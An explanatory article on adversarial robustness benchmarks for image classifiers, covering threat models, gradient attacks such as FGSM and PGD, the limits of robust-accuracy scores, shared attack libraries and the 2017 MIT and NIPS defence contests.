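# Adversarial robustness benchmarks and defence competitions

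## What a robustness score measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Research on it grew quickly after 2013, when researchers showed that the best image classifiers of the day gave wrong answers after changes to an image too small for a person to notice. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) wrote in *RobustBench* that the field had produced more than 3,000 papers, and that it was often unclear which of the many proposed defences worked. Benchmarks and competitions try to find out. They include software libraries of standard attacks, public leaderboards, and open contests in which one team attacks what another has built. They usually report robust accuracy, a percentage that looks like an ordinary test score but behaves differently.

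An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda to which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The pattern moved each value by 0.007 on the scale used inside GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. The classifier's answer changed from "panda", at 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", at 99.3% (*Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture with these figures). The two images look the same to a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the change is too small to survive in an ordinary 8-bit PNG file.

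Random noise reduces a model's accuracy far less than changes computed to fool it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that named adversarial examples. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the model still classified 51% correctly. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, computed for that model, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Because the failures lie in particular directions, an evaluator has to search for them, and a robustness score depends on how well the evaluator searches.

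### What the attacker may do

Every claim of robustness needs a threat model, meaning the stated limits on an attacker. Without limits, an attacker could replace the panda in a photo with a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that without one, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. The goal may be to produce any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack).

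For images, the usual limit on capability is a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the threat model allows. If x is the original image, as a list of n pixel values, and δ is the change, the attacker may submit x + δ as long as the size of δ is at most ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the common ways of measuring that size. Two of them dominate the benchmarks:

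L∞ distance: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

L2 distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The RobustBench leaderboards of Croce and colleagues use an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to about 3% of the range from black to white. Their L2 budget of 0.5 limits the combined change, so the attacker can move one number by half the range or every number by about 2.3/255. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the L∞ budget is 4/255.

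These budgets are set by convention and are small enough that the true label should not change. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey rectangle, so if a defence appears to beat guessing at that budget, its evaluation is faulty. Real attackers don't keep to such limits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend testing within them, because a model that fails inside a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

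The remaining part is the attacker's knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker has the model's code and weights. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, has two main options, one of which is to query the model by sending inputs and observing the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Query counts have fallen since 2019, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 100,000 per image was not abnormal, and NIST now gives fewer than 1,000 as typical of recent methods.

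The other option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on their own model and tries them on the target. How well this works varies widely. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% on the others.

Most evaluations assume the white-box case, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Another reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, an old security rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack, which applies that rule, as one built after the defence is complete, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model.

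### How an attack searches

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Write f for the classifier, yᵢ for the correct label of image xᵢ, N for the number of test images, and 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

clean accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

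The only new part is the minimum, which means that an image counts towards robust accuracy only if no allowed change δ makes the model wrong. Nobody can try every change. Even counting only whole 8-bit steps, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so the number of combinations can run to about 3,780 digits.

So attackers use the gradient, the same calculus that trains the network. Training computes how the loss L (a measure of how wrong the model is) responds to each weight, and changes the weights to lower it. An attack holds the weights θ fixed, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and changes the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

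x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why this crude step works using a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of pixels while the budget per pixel stays fixed, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output.

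Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack since Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaces the single leap with many short steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here t counts the steps, and Π, the projection, moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For example, a pixel might have brightness 100 out of 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, say 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so the brightness can also change direction partway through, which FGSM does not allow. Careful evaluators run the attack several times from different starting points.

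The same search can serve the defender. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The attacker looks for the change to each image that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change (the outer minimum). In practice the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with FGSM, which needs less computation, and the error rate of a digit classifier on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they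 tried.

All this relies on the inner search coming close to the true maximum. To test this empirically, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the gap between them

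Computing the minimum in the definition of robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so evaluators instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Finding an adversarial example proves that an image is not robust, but an attack can miss one that exists. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

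A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the output. *Position* (2025) stresses that the proof holds whatever method the attacker uses. It applies only within the threat model, though, and only to the images that were checked. One common method, interval bound propagation, feeds the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network and calculates lower and upper limits on each unit's value. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst combination of these values, the image is certified as robust. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so many robust images fail the test, and the certified share is a lower bound on the share that is robust.

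On small networks, exact robust accuracy can be computed and compared with the upper bound from an attack and the lower bound from a certificate. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents a solver that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists within the perturbation budget. One of the paper's digit classifiers had a clean accuracy of 73.87%. Under an L∞ budget of 0.4, PGD put its robust accuracy at 60.78%, while an earlier certificate guaranteed only 37.51%. The exact figure was 51.02%, so PGD, a good attack, had missed adversarial examples for almost one test image in ten.

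For larger models, the gap can be so wide that the bounds are of little use. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports on a normally trained text classifier whose robust accuracy against attacks that swap words for synonyms is known only to be between 0% and about 50%.

Most published scores give only the upper bound, so a high score can come from either a strong defence or a weak attack. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) found two CIFAR-10 defences that appeared to have robust accuracies of 75% and 47% under the same budget. Under a stronger attack, the first fell below 10% while the second, Mądry's adversarial training, barely changed, so the original scores had ranked them in the wrong order. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still calls the two explanations "indistinguishable" under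 current evaluation practice. Loose definitions add to the confusion. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the percentage of samples classified correctly under attack, which does not distinguish the measured score from the robustness it is meant to measure.

Gradient masking is one source of such false scores. It occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker, for example by flattening them to zero, without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails and the score goes up, but a transfer or query attack may still succeed because it needs no gradient from the defended model.

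Scores from several attacks can also be combined wrongly. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly. Attack A fools it on 40 of those and attack B on 45, and together they fool it on 60 different images. The model's robust accuracy is 55% under A and 50% under B, but an attacker with both can use whichever works on each image, leaving only 35 classified correctly. The score to report is therefore 35%, which is still an upper bound because a third attack might lower it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image worst case. Averaging the two scores gives 52.5%, which doesn't correspond to any sensible attack strategy, yet Croce and colleagues list an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, that reported averages across attacks.

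The same result can also be reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack works. Here the rate is 63% if it covers only the 95 images the model first got right, or 65% if it covers all 100 and counts the five initial errors as successes. Papers use different denominators, so each needs to state its own.

### A test set that reacts to the model

An ordinary benchmark doesn't have these problems because it tests every model on the same fixed inputs. Accuracy on those inputs is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new data of the same kind. The main error is sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 images, the standard error is at most about half a percentage point.

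A robustness test computes new attack inputs for each model, and the attack may work much better against one design than another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe the defender's task as open-ended because a new attack may work in a way the defender did not anticipate. Testing on a million images would remove nearly all the sampling error, but it would not reveal the adversarial inputs that a weak attack fails to find.

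The clean accuracy of a released model on a fixed test set stays the same, but its robust accuracy can drop years later if somebody writes a better attack. Carlini and colleagues ask later papers to quote the reduced figure. If a defence claimed 99% robust accuracy and a new attack brought it down to 80%, later papers should report 80%, because the original result was wrong.

Robust accuracy would be an average over images even if it were measured exactly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 4/255 does not measure how small a perturbation can fool the model on the inputs where it is most vulnerable.

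A PGD score also depends on the attack's step size, number of steps and number of restarts, and poor choices make a model look more robust than it is. Two laboratories could attack the same network using PGD with different settings and publish different scores. Shared code such as the CleverHans library could at least reduce this problem.

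## Shared attack libraries, from 2016

In the early years of research on defences, each group usually wrote its own attack code. In 2016 four contributors, led by Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, released CleverHans, a free Python library, so that everyone could run the same attacks. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues argue in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016, revised 2018) that scores from separately written attacks "are not comparable to each other", because a good score may only reflect a weak implementation of the attack.

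The CleverHans library is named after a horse, Clever Hans, who seemed to answer arithmetic questions but had learned to read the faces of the people around him. In the documentation for version 1.0.0, the maintainers compare him to models that score very well on ordinary test data without understanding the task.

### How CleverHans works

CleverHans keeps models and attacks separate. A researcher wraps a classifier in the Model class, which lets attacks read the outputs of the network's layers. These include the logits, the raw class scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities. Attackers often prefer logits because a very confident network's probabilities can round to exactly 0 or 1, which makes the gradient vanish. Each attack is a subclass of Attack, whose generate method takes an image and the attack's settings and returns the altered image. Any attack in the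 library can run on any wrapped model that exposes the outputs the attack needs.

Version 1.0.0 of CleverHans came with two tutorials on handwritten digits. One used FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly, and the other used the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, which changes a few pixels by a lot. By version 2.1.0 the library held 11 attacks, including PGD and the attack that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2016. The report had 25 authors by then, because the project added people who contributed code, including Carlini and Jonas Rauber, the main developer of a rival library, Foolbox. The organisers of a 2017 contest between attackers and defenders used CleverHans for their development kit.

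The project asks anyone who publishes a benchmark result to name the library's release version, the attack, and every setting that affects the attack's behaviour. A group comparing its result with one from an earlier paper may use the version used in that paper instead of the latest one. The sample sentence in the current instructions names version 4.0.0 and reports an accuracy of 71.3% under FGSM with "a max-norm eps of 0.3".

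The 2016 sentence included the same 0.3 but not the distance it referred to. An L∞ ("max-norm") budget of 0.3 lets every pixel change by 0.3. The digits in the tutorials have 784 pixels, so this allows an L2 distance of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which is 28 times what an L2 budget of 0.3 would allow.

Fixing a bug in an attack can also change a model's score, which will fall if the bug had made the attack too weak. A bug fix usually raises only the last part of a version number, say from 2.1.0 to 2.1.1, but Papernot and colleagues raise the first part, to 3.0.0, if the fix changes benchmark results. A reader who sees 2.1.0 in one paper and 3.0.0 in another therefore knows that the two scores may not be comparable.

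### Why correct code can still mislead

Papernot and colleagues also write that researchers who use the library can be assured that high accuracy on a benchmark means a robust model. Goodfellow (2018) told readers of *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that benchmarking with CleverHans lets them "be sure" of robustness to the best known attacks. Both statements are too strong, because shared code ensures only that different groups test with the same version of an attack. The attack may still be a poor one for the model in question.

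A correctly implemented attack can still overstate a model's robustness if its settings are poorly chosen. If PGD starts from the original image with a budget of 8/255 and takes 10 steps of 0.5/255, no pixel can change by more than 5/255, so the attack never reaches the edge of its budget. A paper could list all of these settings, as the reporting rule requires, and still publish an inflated robustness figure. The sample sentence has the same weakness because FGSM takes only one step. Two laboratories could reproduce the 71.3% exactly even if PGD, from the same library, would bring the model's accuracy close to zero.

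A well-tuned attack can also fail because nobody designed it for the defence. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The defence then scores well because of gradient masking, even though the attack code works correctly. An attacker who knew about the rounding could compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, and would probably do much better. CleverHans can supply the parts for such an adaptive attack, but a researcher still has to study the defence and put them together.

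### Foolbox, ART and Armory

The CleverHans sample sentence reports accuracy at a fixed budget. Foolbox, which Matthias Bethge's laboratory in Tübingen started in 2017, instead looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. *Foolbox*, the paper that introduced the library, describes this as the most comparable measure of robustness. Researchers don't have to agree on a budget beforehand, because once the distances are known, robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε. Foolbox's original attacks also tuned their own settings while searching, which reduced the risk of a badly chosen step size. A weak search will still return distances that are too large, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

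Early versions of CleverHans required TensorFlow, a software framework for building neural networks. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a rewrite of the Foolbox library that lets the same attack code run on models built in TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX. Researchers can then compare models from different groups without porting the models or the attacks.

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), first released in 2018, covers much more than adversarial examples. It also includes attacks that corrupt training data, copy a model or extract information about its training data, along with defences. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains that version 1.0 extended the library beyond neural networks and images to conventional models and tabular data, largely for companies, whose data often comes in tables.

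Armory, a test bed built for the US military research agency DARPA, runs whole evaluations. The user writes a configuration file that specifies the dataset, model, attack and defence, and Armory runs the test inside a software container. This makes it easier for other people to repeat the entire experiment, including the data preparation, on their own machines. However, Armory takes many of its attacks from ART, so flaws in ART's code can affect Armory's results.

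In 2020 these libraries still lacked many of the attacks that researchers wanted to use. Dong, Fu and colleagues needed 15 attacks for *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020, appendix), but each platform they examined, including CleverHans, Foolbox and ART, had fewer than 10 of them. Most of the available attacks were white-box, which left users with too few of the black-box methods that help to expose gradient masking. These gaps are hard to reconcile with Goodfellow's assurance about the best known attacks.

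Dong and colleagues built their own platform and used each defence's original code and trained models, to avoid introducing errors by reimplementing the defences. They knew of the problems with DEEPSEC, an earlier platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences. Its developers had averaged scores across attacks, and some of their attack code was wrong. They had also tested defences on adversarial examples computed against undefended models. This is a transfer attack, which is a poor measure of what an attacker with access to the defended model could do.

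### The same attack in different libraries

Shared libraries don't solve the original problem if two of them contain different versions of the same attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attack authors' own code. It ran them against five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, some defended and some not. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. This limit allows about 1,000 steps of PGD.

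The team kept the default settings where possible, but made an exception for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which most libraries run for 10,000 steps and repeat several times by default. Dong and colleagues had used 100 steps of the same attack for their main curves, so readers need to know the settings as well as the attack's name.

For each image, Cinà and colleagues recorded the smallest perturbation that the attack found within the limit. From these distances they drew a curve of robust accuracy against ε; a stronger attack pushes the curve down and leaves less area under it. They also built a reference curve from the smallest distance that any of the attacks had found for each image. An attack's score on one model, its local optimality, is then:

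local optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the same area under the reference curve. For example, if ρ is 0.95 and ε₀ is 2.5, then ρ·ε₀ is 2.375. If the reference area is 0.8 and the attack's is 1.2, the score is 1.175/1.575, or about 75%. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%. An attack's global optimality is its average score over several models.

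Some of the L2 results for CIFAR-10 show how much depends on the code and on the model under attack (local optimality, %):

| Attack and source of the code | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Gradient-obfuscating defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, four libraries | 44.3–45.5 | 35.9–36.0 | 37.8–38.6 |
| APGD, original authors | 97.9 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| APGD, ART | 95.8 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
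| Carlini–Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.5 | 61.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 94.4 | 67.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ART | 84.8 | 68.8 | 58.0 |
| FAB, original authors | 96.8 | 93.6 | 1.4 |

The libraries nearly agree on FGSM, which has little to configure besides the budget. They differ far more on APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. APGD is part of AutoAttack, a standard test since 2020. ART's version comes within about two points of the original on the undefended model but falls more than 40 points behind on the adversarially trained one. Testing the code only on an undefended model would probably have missed the problem.

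The gap is even wider under L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. APGD's global optimality on CIFAR-10 is then 90.9% with the original code and 26% with ART's. Cinà and colleagues traced this to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points, while the original starts from one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes allowed before the attack could try smaller perturbations. Part of the difference therefore comes from the experiment's limit on passes, and ART's version might well catch up with more computing time or a single start.

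An attack's original code isn't always the strongest version. In AttackBench's ImageNet tests under L∞, the original APGD scores 39.1%, while the version in AdvLib, another attack library, scores 97%. The two use different loss functions by default, which may explain the gap. Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed co-wrote both AttackBench and AdvLib, so they had a stake in the comparison, but they have published the benchmark's code for others to check.

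Some implementations failed outright. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, which processed 128 images at a time, the TorchAttacks library's APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Even with no limit on the perturbation, its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, about the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. When the team processed images one at a time, its success rate was 98.5%, level with the best. Other attacks crashed, including one in Foolbox and one released by its original authors.

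With an unlimited budget, an attack should fool the model on every image, so a success rate well below 100% suggests a fault. This test catches the TorchAttacks failure but misses weaker faults. Foolbox's version of DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, passes with a 100% success rate on the gradient-obfuscating defence, but its L2 optimality is 0.9% because the changes it finds are far larger than necessary.

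FAB (fast adaptive boundary), another attack that searches for small perturbations, is the clearest example of a good implementation failing on a particular model. The original implementation scores 96.8% on the undefended model but 1.4% on the gradient-obfuscating defence. A researcher who tested that defence with FAB alone could have reported a high robust accuracy at a small budget. APGD found much smaller perturbations on the same model, but its 92.8% score is relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, all of which use gradients. If the defence weakened all of them, the reference curve would also be too high, and a score near 100% would not mean that the attack had come close to the smallest possible perturbation.

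The AttackBench team warns on its website that faulty evaluations may have inflated results in published work. The team did not retest that work, so it is unclear how many results are affected. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to check off-the-shelf attack code before relying on it, especially for safety-critical systems or regulation.

### Maintenance in 2026

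ART appears to be the best maintained of these libraries, though work on it has slowed. According to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, its latest version in June 2026 was 1.20.1, from July 2025, and it had 27,716 downloads in 30 days. Its repository was last updated in December 2025, according to Good First Issue, a site that lists open-source projects. A security flaw in ART became public in May 2026. In one component, loading a malicious model file for a robustness test can run an attacker's code, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry. The flaw affects versions up to 1.20.1, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) entry still listed its status as "new" in July.

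People still use Foolbox, but its development has almost stopped. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, reported 13,827 monthly downloads. The latest release was more than two years old. The service counted no commits (saved changes to the code) over the previous year, although someone had pushed an update to the repository in December 2025.

A laboratory at the University of Toronto took over maintenance of CleverHans from Goodfellow and Papernot, and version 4.0.0 added support for PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2. The library is now dormant. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 130 code contributors in all and 10 April 2024 as the date of the last repository update. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *cleverhans by cleverhans-lab* page showed the last commit as two years old. The README still describes the library as "under continual development" and lists Python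 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7 among the versions the maintainers test it on.

Old results are becoming harder to check as the software ages. ART 1.20.0 dropped TensorFlow 1 and another old framework, MXNet, along with any attacks that existed only for them, according to the release notes on NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page. CleverHans 4.0.0 also dropped TensorFlow 1. Anyone who follows CleverHans's rule and repeats a 2018 benchmark with version 2.1.0 therefore has to install TensorFlow 1, which its developers no longer support.

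## The first contests, 2017

Shared attack code made tests easier to repeat, but most researchers still attacked their own defences. In the summer of 2017, two groups invited outsiders to supply the attacks. Mądry's group at MIT challenged people to fool a single network. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised a contest at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers ran every submitted attack against every defence.

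### One network, four years of attacks

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits. Its 10,000 test images have 28 × 28 pixels each, with brightness from 0 to 1. For the MNIST challenge, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on adversarial examples made with PGD, under an L∞ budget of 0.3. They released the architecture and training code but kept the weights secret, so entrants could train copies of the network but couldn't compute gradients on the original.

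The group also published a SHA-256 hash of the weights file. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single weight would give a different string. When the group released the weights in October 2017, anyone could recompute the hash to check that the group had not swapped in a more robust network after seeing the attacks.

Each entrant emailed an altered copy of the whole test set. The organisers checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3, ran the secret network on the images and replied with its predictions. The best entry of this phase came from AdvGAN, a neural network that generates adversarial examples, and lowered the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%. Florian Tramèr of Stanford had already lowered it to 93.54% in July by running PGD against three independently trained copies of the network.

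In November the organisers opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks on the released weights. They started it with some standard attacks of their own, and other researchers added 12 entries over the next four years. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
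| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PCROS Attack | October 2020 | 88.04% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Every row uses the same network, images and budget. The first three rows also share a date, so the drop from 96.36% to 89.62%, or 674 of the 10,000 images, is due entirely to how hard the organisers searched. Over nearly four more years, outside researchers with full access to the weights lowered the best result by only another 162 images.

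This slow decline is good evidence for the defence. If the network's score had depended on gradient masking, somebody would probably have found a way round it in that time, and the accuracy would have collapsed. Square Attack is especially informative because it searches at random and needs no gradients, yet it came within a quarter of a point of the best result. The leaderboard also fits the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that attacks using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. However, 88.00% is an upper bound. It comes from one submitted file, and an attacker who picked the most damaging version of each image from all the files might get below it.

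The challenge shows less about robustness in general, because MNIST is unusually easy to defend. Mądry and colleagues found that only three of the 32 filters in the first layer of the trained networks did anything. These three scale a pixel's brightness, subtract a constant and set any negative result to zero. A dark pixel therefore comes out as zero even if an attacker has brightened it a little. This suits digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white, but it would destroy much of the detail in a photograph.

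Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, argue that rounding pixels to black or white gives similar robustness on MNIST without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues built the tricks they had found into networks by hand, but a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image. The two groups may have built different things, but both results suggest caution in applying lessons from digits to photographs.

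Other researchers objected to the limit of 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped it and looked for changes that were small in L1 distance instead. Their examples changed some pixels by more than the contest allowed but looked barely altered, and they transferred to the network. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested under several distance measures and concluded that MNIST was "far from being solved". The 88.00% applies only to the threat model that the organisers had stated, so neither paper contradicts it.

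Madry and colleagues opened a CIFAR-10 challenge in July 2017 with the same rules and a budget of 8/255. While the weights were secret, no outside entry beat the organisers' transfer attack, which reduced the model's accuracy to 63.39%. After the weights were released, FGSM lowered accuracy to about 55% and 20-step PGD to 47.04%. By August 2018 the best outside attack had lowered it to 44.71%, so white-box attacks again improved slowly after the first PGD result. Secrecy made more difference than on MNIST. The best white-box attack left accuracy almost 19 points lower than the best transfer attack did, compared with under five points on MNIST.

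### How the NIPS contest worked

The NIPS contest tested more than a hundred defences, while each MIT challenge tested only one, and it had separate tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Entrants in the attack tracks wrote programs that altered images to fool unknown classifiers. In the targeted track, the programs had to make the classifier give a specific wrong label, which the organisers chose for each image. Entrants in the defence track submitted a classifier. Kurakin and colleagues, who ran the contest, had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences for the final round by the deadline of 1 October 2017.

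The organisers wanted photographs that no entrant had trained on. They collected new ones that fitted ImageNet's 1,000 classes, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept 5,000 secret for the final. The labelling method favours images that at least one existing classifier gets right, so the contest's scores are not comparable with accuracy on ImageNet itself.

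For the final, the organisers split the 5,000 images into 50 batches of 100. They drew an L∞ budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, gave the attack programs that budget, and ran every attack on every batch. If an altered image exceeded the budget, they cut the change back to the limit. They then ran every defence on every altered batch. Each program ran in an isolated software container and had 500 seconds per batch. Attack programs could not query the defences for their outputs.

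Suppose A is the set of attacks, D the set of defences, N the number of images, xₖ the k-th image, yₖ its correct label and tₖ the target label. The three scores are:

score of defence d = (1 / (|A|·N)) · Σ over a in A, Σₖ 1[d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ]

score of non-targeted attack a = (1 / (|D|·N)) · Σ over d in D, Σₖ 1[d(a(xₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

score of targeted attack a = (1 / (|D|·N)) · Σ over d in D, Σₖ 1[d(a(xₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ]

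A defence's score was its accuracy averaged over all the attacks, and an attack's score was its success rate averaged over all the defences. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored zero on the images it failed to process, and the organisers did not use it to score the other side. The published totals imply that 145 attacks and 105 defences counted, or about 76 million classifications.

After the contest, the organisers also computed a worst-case score for each defence, which had no effect on the ranking:

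worst-case score of defence d = min over a in A of (1/N) · Σₖ 1[d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ]

This is the defence's accuracy against the single attack that reduced it most. It is a more lenient measure than the per-image worst case that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

### High averages and low minimums

A team from Tsinghua University, TSAIL, won all three tracks. Its defence classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack that hurt it most. The best worst-case score, 53.6%, belonged to the defence in 24th place:

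| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

With 145 attacks in the average, one attack can barely move it. The attack that fooled TSAIL's defence on 88% of the images lowered its average by only about 0.6 points. A small example with ten attacks shows how the two ways of scoring can reverse a ranking:

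| | Accuracy under each of nine attacks | Accuracy under the tenth | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 98% | 10% | 89.2% | 10% |
| Defence B | 85% | 60% | 82.5% | 60% |

Defence A has the higher average, but an attacker who knows about the tenth attack would much rather face A than B. The average also depends on who enters. If ten more people submitted attacks as weak as the first nine, A's average would rise to 93.6% without any change to A, while its minimum would stay at 10%.

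The real contest had many weak attacks. Sixty-five of the 156 submissions came from the targeted track, and Kurakin and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker than non-targeted ones, but they still counted towards the defence averages. Someone outside the organising team tried an alternative scoring scheme, modelled on Google's PageRank, that gave attacks more credit for beating strong defences. It moved the fourth-placed non-targeted attack, by a team called iwiwi, into first place.

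The minimum reflects only the attacks that entrants submitted, so an unusual defence may get a high worst-case score because nobody entered an attack that suits it. The 53.6% is therefore better evidence than an average of 87.2%, but it's still an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain against a determined attacker.

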